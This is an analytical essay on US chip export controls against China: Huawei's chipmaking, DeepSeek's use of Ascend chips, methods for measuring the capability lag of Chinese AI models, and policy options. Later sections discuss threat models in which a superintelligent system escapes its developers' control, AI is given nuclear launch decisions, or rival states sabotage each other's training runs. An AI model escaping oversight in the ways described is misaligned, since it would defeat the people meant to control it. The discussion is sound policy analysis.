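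Suppose a country makes 20 units of computing power a year and imports 80, while its rival buys 400. Export controls then cut the country's imports to 30. Its own factories respond by raising output to 30, and the rival, which faces no controls, doubles its purchases to 800. The country now makes half of the computing power it adds each year, up from 20 percent. But it adds only 60 units a year instead of 100, and its rival adds about 13 times as much as it does, up from 4 times.

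Chinese companies' share of their home market, when measured by brand, also includes chips made partly abroad. Investigators who took apart a Huawei Ascend 910C found dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. CFR reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI says Huawei bought them for about $500 million through another Chinese company, Sophgo. TSMC says it followed the rules, and it stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. Each 910C needs two dies, so three million would be enough for up to 1.5 million chips, nearly twice what Huawei made in all of 2025.

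The performance gap between individual chips is widening as well. On paper, Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as many low-precision operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expected the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. In September 2026, Huawei has since moved up the release of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). If that chip is twice as fast as the 950, as Huawei promises, the gap would be about nine times instead, which is still wider than it is now. Huawei also admits that it can't make enough chips, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

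### Controls on chips and controls on machines

A ban on selling chips to China takes effect as soon as shipments stop, but it becomes less useful as China's own chips improve. Restrictions on chipmaking machines have little effect on output at first, because China keeps the machines it already has, but they can hold its factories back a decade later. For example, SMIC's lack of an extreme ultraviolet machine matters more in 2026 than it did in 2019, when ASML would have delivered the first one.

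Chinese companies had time to stock up on high-bandwidth memory, so nearly two years passed before the ban on it became a severe constraint. Dies from TSMC also delayed the effect of other restrictions. China's output in 2025 therefore made the controls look less effective than they were.

The argument that controls backfire applies mainly to a ban on chips alone, the policy that Allen considered self-defeating in 2022. When the controls also cover chipmaking machines and memory, Chinese chipmakers get more customers than they can supply. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's planned 750,000 units of the 950PR were expected to fall short of demand.

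Someone who accepts the backfire argument might therefore want Washington to sell chips to China but keep restricting chipmaking machines. IFP objects that American chips would add to China's computing power without replacing domestic production. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, a shipment from Nvidia doesn't take away a sale. The shipment would probably lower the price Huawei can charge, though, leaving Huawei with less money to invest. IFP also expects Beijing to use procurement rules to keep demand for domestic chips high, whatever Washington does.

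Restrictions on chipmaking machines can also backfire, though more slowly. Before the controls tightened, Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 percent of their home market. CSIS puts their share at 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, above the government's 30 percent target, although much of the equipment probably goes into factories for older kinds of chips. American Affairs describes two competing groups of toolmakers, one of which is led by Huawei and includes thousands of affiliated companies. It says the push for domestic tools now comes more from competition with America in AI and the need to replace Nvidia.

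Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have also reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. A prototype is far from a machine that can print good chips continuously in a factory, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have such machines before 2030.

Huawei's other way around the restrictions is to stack one layer of circuits on top of another, to fit more transistors into the same area without making them smaller. It calls this LogicFolding. The American controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got about 27 percent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the last quarter. Huawei says the technique raised the density of a phone chip by 54 percent. AI chips are much larger and hotter, and the first Ascend to use the technique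 isn't due until 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack denser circuits.

Any boost the controls give China's chip industry would matter little to the race if superintelligence arrived before 2030. The later it arrives, the more that boost weakens the case for the controls.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's software

The argument that the controls backfire has recently gained the most ground in software. An AI chip reaches its top speed only if the code keeps all its parts busy. Nvidia's software, CUDA, has had many years of corrections from demanding customers, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has had far fewer. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

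Since then the two companies have worked closely together. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the partnership as a trade. Huawei has chips but no leading AI laboratory to show what those chips can do, and DeepSeek has good models but can't buy enough chips. They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028.

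On December 1 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950, and said the chips were already handling substantial traffic. During a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first word of an answer and then received about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It helped that DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input. The same code runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek hasn't given up on American hardware.

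Nvidia may be losing technical help from DeepSeek's engineers, who now give that kind of help to Huawei. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) reports that Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese company 01.AI, said on a podcast that Huang once visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice, and that they suggested improvements to Nvidia's chips. The visit probably took place around 2024.

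Shan and Patel call Huawei's software mature, while Epoch AI says it is years behind CUDA. They may be judging different things. DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at programming close to the hardware, and they have made Huawei's chips work for their own models, which a less expert company would find harder. DeepSeek's December release also concerns inference, which tolerates faulty chips better than training does. A faulty chip may spoil a few answers during inference, but it can stop a training run that uses thousands of chips.

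Ascend chips could be good value for inference. If a 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses, it moves as much data per second per dollar as a $40,000 B300. Huawei is also looking for foreign customers. It planned to open its Ascend 950 cloud service to the rest of the world on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). It has also explored markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But while chips are scarce, serving foreign customers leaves fewer Ascends for Chinese developers.

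### What the controls added

China would have tried to build its own chips even without the controls. CSIS estimates that the government has put $150 billion into the effort since 2014, aiming to make 70 percent of its chips at home by 2025. It reached about 30 percent. Neither the state money nor three years of American controls had closed the gap.

According to CSIS, Chinese companies had resisted official pressure to buy worse chips from domestic suppliers, but the controls made them fear losing access to foreign chips, so buying domestic ones became a form of insurance. This is plausible, but many other things changed at about the same time. Washington had already blacklisted Huawei in 2019, which 凤凰网 describes as the moment when many Chinese technology companies understood how exposed they were. Demand for AI chips has also grown rapidly since 2022, and Beijing has ordered some companies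 to replace foreign chips. These include telecom operators, which reportedly have until 2027.

CSIS notes that China's production of integrated circuits fell by 9.8 percent in 2022, but the controls on AI chips can't explain much of the drop because they only began that October.

Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 is more informative, because it suggests that lifting the controls would not end China's drive for self-sufficiency. A critic can reply that the controls taught Beijing not to trust American suppliers. That may well be true, but it is a better argument against imposing the controls in 2022 than for lifting them now, because China would get the chips and still distrust American suppliers.

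The evidence from the Cold War is mixed. Starting in 1949, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Soviet engineers copied American computers and chips, and Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* that the copying kept them behind. But the embargo didn't stop every sale. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for making submarine propellers.

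France is a closer parallel to the backfire argument. In the 1960s Washington blocked the sale of a powerful computer that the French nuclear weapons programme wanted, and President Charles de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a state programme to build a French computer industry. France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968, but its computer companies never seriously threatened IBM. China has a better chance than either country had, because its home market is enormous and its AI companies compete hard enough to tell a chipmaker quickly when its products are bad.

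### Scarcity and open models

The controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. A developer that can't get enough chips to serve users worldwide can let other people run its model on their own chips. Companies that worry about losing access to American technology also have a reason to prefer a model they can keep on their own computers and modify.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The study counted "forks", the copies programmers make of a project to change it, and compared Chinese and American language-model projects around major American policy announcements. Forks of the average Chinese project rose by 0.143 a week, compared with 0.012 for the average American one. The difference was largest around the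 export controls that directly restricted compute. After 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted toward methods for compressing models and running them efficiently.

Jin and colleagues present this as an association, and there are good reasons not to infer that the controls caused it. The controls of October 2022 came a month before ChatGPT, and those of December 2024 came in the same month as DeepSeek-V3. Either release could have drawn Chinese programmers to GitHub. Beijing was also promoting open collaboration in its Internet Plus policy of 2015, years before the October 2022 controls. The race for users that Chan describes also gave companies a commercial reason to collaborate openly.

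The controls probably strengthened Chinese developers' existing habit of publishing their best models. This puts them at a disadvantage in the race to superintelligence, because everyone else, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can study those models, while American companies mostly don't publish their own best ones.

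## Whether Chinese models have fallen further behind

Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so outsiders can download them and test how far they lag behind American ones. American government testers put the lag at about eight months in April 2026 and six in June, and the leading Chinese model of July was probably four to six months behind. In the autumn, American models widened their lead in test scores again. The gap alone doesn't show whether the controls work, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them.

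### How to measure a lag

Most estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are today. Another measure is a forecast of how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated both for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. K3 was about five months behind on the first measure. On the second, the trend suggested that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement.

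Models rarely take all the same tests, and some tests are much harder than others, so researchers need a common scale. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation borrows one from the statistics of school exams. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated each model as a student with an ability θ and each question as having a difficulty δ. The probability of a correct answer is then

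*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. The researchers choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed results. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a similar formula for whole benchmarks.

Epoch AI measures the lag in months by taking the best Chinese score on each day and counting back to the last day when the best American model was no better. The lag therefore grows by a day for every day without a new Chinese record, and drops suddenly when a better Chinese model comes out. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag ranged from four to 14 months and averaged seven.

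Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage instead, which is much less informative because it depends on the test's scale. If both models answer nearly every question correctly, a gap of 3 percent can represent many months of progress. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April 2026 that Stanford's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models. That same month, CAISI tested V4 Pro and found it eight months behind. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent by October.

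### Why the lag usually looks too short

Public benchmarks make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. Developers choose which results to publish, and they can train on problems that resemble the public ones. In DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, found that V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

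Individual tests show the difference. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics contests, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

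Unreleased American models also make the lag look too short. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. Selected partners got it in April, and the public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, in June. Measuring the lag from Fable 5's release therefore starts the count three and a half months late. This may be the most serious error for the race argument, because a developer can use a model for its own research long before selling it. Chinese developers may also hold models back, but scaling01 thinks American companies' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the true lag.

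Distillation, or training on American models' answers, shortens the lag in a different way, by making the Chinese models better. The measured lag therefore correctly describes what customers can use, but it understates how far behind Chinese developers would be if they had to make the same progress alone. Distillation can also leave a model strong on familiar tasks and weak elsewhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*) judged that K3 was "somewhat distilled" and probably did better on benchmarks than in practical work.

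A few other biases lengthen the measured lag. CAISI turned off some of the safeguards on American models to measure their maximum abilities, which ordinary customers can't fully use. It downloads Chinese models whose weights are public, so it could miss a better one that a company had kept private. CAISI also belongs to the department that writes the export controls, although its finding that the lag had shrunk to six months did not make the controls look effective. On balance, the published lags probably understate the gap between what the two countries' developers can do on their own.

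### The lag from 2023 to late 2026

When the controls began in October 2022, some experts thought American technology was at least three years ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). The first usable measurement of the gap starts with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model passed it until May 2024.

| Date | Chinese model | American level it had reached | Lag | Source |
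|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First to pass GPT-4 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months | Epoch AI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI's first reasoning model, September 2024 | 4 months | CNAS |
| December 2025 | Qwen3-Max and others | Just below o3, April 2025 | About 8 months | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI |
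| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |

The rows come from different methods, so a difference of a month or two between them means little. Even so, Chinese developers clearly caught up a lot between 2023 and early 2025, while the controls were in force. Since then, the lag has varied between about four and eight months, with no obvious trend.

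K3 caused the biggest argument. It beat every American model in a popular ranking of web design code, and Axios took that ranking at face value in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, just behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). That score would put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

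K3 was further behind on harder tests. The Decoder reports that it solved about 39 percent of the most difficult problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks included no such test. The table's estimate of K3's lag relies partly on Moonshot's own figures, so it may be a little low. The newsletter Interconnects suggested a lag of three to five months, and Mowshowitz suggested at least four months and probably six.

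Hacking tests show the same pattern. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that leading open models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes that the lag was somewhat longer when a model had to carry out a long attack on a simulated network. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in one such attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, the best American models ran code of their choice on an average of 20, and K3 on none, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

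In early December 2026, no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten. The best one, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Artificial Analysis had rebuilt its index in the meantime, giving 60 percent of the weight to questions that aren't public and 55 percent to complex tasks for AI agents. Chinese models do worse on both, so part of the widening comes from the better test.

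The rest of the widening is real. In a little over a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. The November restriction on rented chips can hardly explain this, because developers had done most of the training for those models before it took effect. Expressing the new gap in months would require testing older American models on the new index to see when one of them scored 47.

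The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, open models, nearly all the best of which are Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight points on its index. It estimates that the American frontier had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, eight points would take nearly seven months. Mowshowitz made the same point about K3, writing that "the months are denser now".

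### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls is the difference between China's current lag and the lag it would have if it had been free to buy chips since 2022, so the current lag alone can't show whether the controls have worked. If China is six months behind today but would have been two months behind without the controls, they have gained the United States four months. If it would have been six months behind anyway, they have gained nothing.

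The likely effect of the controls is also too small to see in the series. Estimates of how much the controls have widened the compute gap imply that they add 1.5 to 3.5 months to the lag, so without them the average would have been 3.5 to 5.5 months instead of seven. But the measured lag has varied by four months since the start of 2025, mostly depending on who had just released a model, and that variation could easily hide an effect of two or three months.

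Comparing China's lag before and after the controls doesn't show their effect either. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the controls began, so there was little competition in chatbots before then to compare with. Chinese companies also kept buying slightly weaker Nvidia chips until late 2023.

Another useful comparison is with France, which can buy whatever chips it likes. Its leading developer, Mistral, released Medium 3 in May 2025. The model scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139.3 of DeepSeek-R1, which was four months older. Unrestricted access to chips is therefore not enough to reach the frontier. But Mistral is a small company in a country with far fewer AI developers than China, so its results are weak evidence of what Alibaba or ByteDance would do with the same access.

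If a shortage of chips is holding Chinese developers back, they should do worst on the work that takes the most compute. Their weak results in hard mathematics and long attacks fit this, as does Mowshowitz's view that K3 was further behind in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, than in the later stages. But distillation would produce much the same pattern, because it helps most with the later stages and with tasks that a teacher model has already solved.

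### Founders, customers and a shortage of chips

Chinese developers often name chips as their main problem. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek did so before the company became famous. At the Tsinghua conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers took up most of the company's compute, while OpenAI could use much of its own for research on new models.

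Executives whose companies are behind have an obvious reason to blame Washington rather than their own teams. But saying publicly that the chip bans hurt them encourages the people who wrote the bans. Lin's remark is the most useful because it describes where the chips go. It also suggests that a shortage may affect customers before it affects benchmark scores.

A tester needs only a few copies of a model to run a benchmark, but a company serving millions of people needs thousands. Suppose a company uses 60 units of compute for research and 40 to serve customers, and then loses 30. If it keeps all 60 for research, its next model would be as good as planned and its benchmark lag would not change, but it would have only a quarter as much capacity for customers.

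In February 2025, soon after its R1 model made it famous, DeepSeek stopped letting software developers add money to their accounts and blamed a shortage of server capacity. This shows only that DeepSeek had too few chips for a sudden rush of demand, since American companies also limit heavy users when they run short of chips.

Prices are a more recent sign. In the spring of 2026, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Huxiu reports that by early December, an average task on the Artificial Analysis index cost $5.08 with Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which scored 42, and $1.01 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57. A company short of chips might charge more to hold down demand. But a model that reasons at greater length also costs more per task, and scaling01 found that K3 reasoned less efficiently than American models. The comparison is still bad for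 companies that competed mainly by offering good AI at a low price.

Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200, so Chinese companies that had planned to use it for inference now have to change their plans. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-owned *Global Times*, quotes analysts who expect this to speed up the move to Huawei's and Cambricon's chips, which can already handle many inference tasks. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June, so demand for inference is high. Developers can't train models on Ascend chips that are being used for inference, so meeting Beijing's AI Plus targets leaves them with fewer chips for training.

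Customers outside China are less affected, because they can run the open models on Nvidia chips, as CAISI did. But much of the revenue then goes to the chips' owners.

### A tenfold gap inside China

DeepSeek has about a tenth as much compute as ByteDance's Seed division. By the lag formula, it should be seven months behind. Yet CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested up to April 2026. Z.ai took the lead in June and Moonshot in July, and MiniMax was first in December. None of them is among China's richest technology companies. At the end of 2025, the best models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were within one point of each other on Epoch AI's index, despite the companies' different sizes.

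This is the best evidence that compute matters less than supporters of the controls think. If having a tenth of ByteDance's compute doesn't hold DeepSeek back, the same shortage may not hold China back against America.

Part of the answer is selection, because China has many AI developers and people notice the small ones whose gambles paid off. If ten small companies each have a modest chance of matching ByteDance, one of them probably will, and a different one may do it next time. That fits how the lead keeps changing. Small developers can also learn from larger ones at home and abroad, so each benefits from more compute than it owns. ByteDance may also have used its chips less well, or put more of them into products such as video.

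America has similar exceptions. In July 2026 scaling01 found that Google, which has some of the most compute of any company in the world, was behind the leading Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index. By December Google was back in the top ten and the Chinese developers were not. Compute is evidently a poor predictor of which company will have the best model in a given month, but it could still be a good predictor of which country will, because a country with several well-supplied developers needs only one of them to succeed.

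### November 2026 as an experiment

On November 19, 2026, the United States began to restrict the supply of chips to data centres that rent to Chinese developers. That month Nvidia also stopped shipping licensed chips to China. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If chips or American models' answers matter as much as people claim, these changes should have a large effect on Chinese models.

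Reuters reported on November 26, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. The model has about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective defences against distillation were part of the reason for the delay. On November 23 Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, an upgrade of an earlier model with a quarter as many parameters as GLM-5.5. The company says a redesign made GLM-5.4 as good as models roughly three or four times its size.

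Everything else reported about Z.ai's delay is expectation. Z.ai hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) calculates that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027. The same article cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia chips outside China had been decisive for K3. All of these claims come from unnamed insiders.

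The new licensing rule can't be the main reason Z.ai missed its November release date for GLM-5.5. The model should have been nearly finished before the rule existed, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence. The delay is better evidence that Z.ai depended on American models' answers, although chips were scarce all autumn and big models often run late for ordinary technical reasons.

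Losing overseas chips would set Moonshot back much more than the average suggests. Rented compute is perhaps a quarter to a third of what Chinese companies use, and by the formula, losing it would add only a month or so to their lag. If the next model takes a fixed amount of calculation, a doubled interval between releases implies that Moonshot would lose about half of its compute, which by the formula adds two months to its lag. Calculating the lag from the release schedule gives a similar answer. A company that is five months behind on release day is eight months behind on average if it releases every six months, and 11 months behind if it releases every 12 months.

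Other Chinese developers will release models in the meantime, so the national lag should grow by less than Moonshot's own.

Even these expected delays have two causes, because Moonshot is short of chips and has also lost easy access to the models it usually distils. Since OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, it has reportedly begun to distil models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The two problems make each other worse, since a developer that can't distil needs more chips to make the same progress, just when it has fewer. The combined delay could therefore be longer than the sum of the two separate delays.

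A cleaner test would need a developer that lost its rented chips but kept access to its teacher models, or one that lost the models but kept the chips. Moonshot may come close to the first case if Google and Meta fail to stop it from using those models. DeepSeek is closer to the second, since it is moving much of its work to Huawei's chips and has less to lose from the rule.

### What each side should expect in 2027

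People who say the controls have failed point to DeepSeek and K3. They are right that four years of controls did not stop Chinese companies from building models a few months behind the best, and that until mid-2026 the lag showed no sign of growing. The controls may still have had an effect, since the same companies might have been closer without them. People who say the controls work rely on that possibility, which fits the gap in compute and what the founders say. But they could make the same argument about any result unless they commit to a prediction.

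The trend lines scaling01 drew in July 2026 are a rough substitute for the missing comparison because they show where Chinese developers were heading before November. On those trends, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview around December 23, 2026, and almost certainly by late February 2027. Z.ai would match it around December 31, with a range extending into April. The trends already reflect the effects of the earlier controls, so they can test only the new restrictions.

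If the controls matter little, GLM-5.5 should arrive early in 2027 at about that level, and the national lag should stay between four and eight months. Cleverer methods and Huawei's chips would make up for the lost rentals. Companies that had relied heavily on overseas chips should do no worse than those that hadn't.

If the controls matter a lot, both companies should miss those dates by months, Moonshot by more than DeepSeek. If Kimi K4 is the first Chinese model to match Mythos Preview and arrives in mid-2027, Chinese developers will have taken about 15 months to match it. The lag should also grow most on long tasks and for the largest models, and prices or waiting times should get worse before benchmark scores do. A lag of up to nine months, the figure in the headline of Ahmed's article, would not be enough to show that the controls matter a lot, because V4 Pro was already eight months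 behind in April 2026.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the *Global Times* that the gap "could persist for quite some time", and CNBC reported that it could widen through 2027. Both predictions could be right for reasons that have little to do with chips in China. If American developers keep speeding up as they did in the autumn, the gap in capability will widen even if Chinese developers get everything they want. If distillation kept Chinese models close, they will fall behind wherever American companies block it, and getting the rented chips back will not be enough for them to catch up.

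## What the United States could do with a lead

If Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, Washington will have to decide what to do with the extra months. It could sprint to superintelligence before China catches up, slow down and use the time to make AI safer, or offer to give up some of the lead in exchange for an agreement that limits both countries. The choice matters for export controls because a chip ban that helps with a sprint may get in the way of an agreement.

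### Sprinting to superintelligence

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American sprint to superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. The race argument seems to recommend such a sprint if the first country to build superintelligence can dominate the rest. The paper bases its warning on two assumptions it shares with that argument: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

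On those assumptions, an American system that could disable China's nuclear weapons would threaten the Chinese state's survival, so Beijing would have good reason to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman mention cyberattacks, conventional weapons and even tactical nuclear weapons, which China might use against data centres and chip factories. Beijing might gamble that Washington would rather keep such a war limited than start a nuclear exchange.

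China would have reason to attack only if it understood the stakes, knew about the American project, and did not expect to win the race itself. A well-informed government would understand the stakes, and a project that needs the world's largest data centres would be hard to hide. China would expect to win only if the race were close, in which case America might lose. Chip controls increase the risk of an attack, because China has more reason to attack if it has no hope of winning.

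Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that China would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until somebody builds it. A government also seems unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over computers that look harmless, especially if it can't be sure of destroying the whole programme. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take the same risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories. The *Qiushi* essay makes it harder to assume that Beijing would fail to recognise an intelligence explosion.

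War could also start by mistake. Unlike the number of missiles, an AI system's capability is hard for spies to measure, so both governments might enter a crisis expecting to win. A government that feared a sudden attack might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions.

Even without a war, the winner might lose control of the system it had built. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that made it, though they don't estimate how likely a loss of control is. A decisive advantage also requires capabilities to improve very quickly, which leaves less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

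If the developers do keep control, a few people would have enormous power over the rest of the country. A sprint would make this more likely, because speed and secrecy shut out the public. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an American monopoly could produce an American dictator. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to beat China in order to protect democracy.

People who think losing to China is worse can fairly reply that if China would build superintelligence anyway, American restraint would move the danger of losing control to Chinese laboratories and add the danger of Chinese domination. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent, a fear Rendall and colleagues call reasonable. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) wrote in October 2025 that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to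 China", and pointed to Alibaba's $53 billion investment plan.

This reply depends on China sprinting toward superintelligence, and Beijing's spending so far suggests that it isn't. An American sprint might lead China to start one, and the reply would then be correct because of what America did.

### Deterring a sprint with sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed a way to deter both the United States and China from racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025, suggests that each government threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Sabotage would start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and could end with strikes on data centres. A government that expected its project to be sabotaged would have little reason to start it. The paper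 calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

They were wary of a race. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they warned that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind, much as some people said "better dead than Red" during the Cold War.

The proposal has many critics. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out changes it would need before it could deter anyone. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation would certainly be terrible. But AI improves gradually, on servers that also run AI services for customers, so it is unclear what should trigger an attack. A cyberattack might delay a training run by only a few weeks, and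 the victim would protect its next run better. Bombing data centres would be more effective, but few governments would believe a threat to bomb a nuclear power to stop it developing AI.

The idea is still useful as a description of what could happen, because a government that is losing the race could try sabotage even if no one has adopted it as a doctrine.

### When pausing becomes the better choice

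Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when a state would pause out of self-interest. Their model has a leader and a follower, and each chooses to race or to pause. Four quantities decide which choice is better:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far ahead the leader is.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 1 − *W*.
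- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states, whichever of them built it.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the outcome depend less on who is ahead.

A state that pauses and still wins is certain to keep control, while one that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing it. The 15 percent figure is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, 38 to 51 percent of whom gave such disasters at least a 10 percent chance.

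If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ))

If only one of them races, its greater speed shifts the gap by 0.15 in its favour. A state's expected payoff is then

*P*(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + *P*(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *s* is its own chance of keeping control if it wins and *r* is its rival's.

In this example, the lead is small (Δ = 0.1), uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1) and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1). If both states race and *C* is 1, the leader's payoff is 0.73 × (0.85 − 0.15) + 0.27 × (0 − 0.15) = 0.47. The same formula gives the other payoffs.

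| Leader | Follower | Leader's chance of winning | Payoffs to leader and follower if *C* = 1 | Payoffs to leader and follower if *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 73% | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Races | Pauses | 92% | 0.65 and −0.06 | 0.09 and −0.62 |
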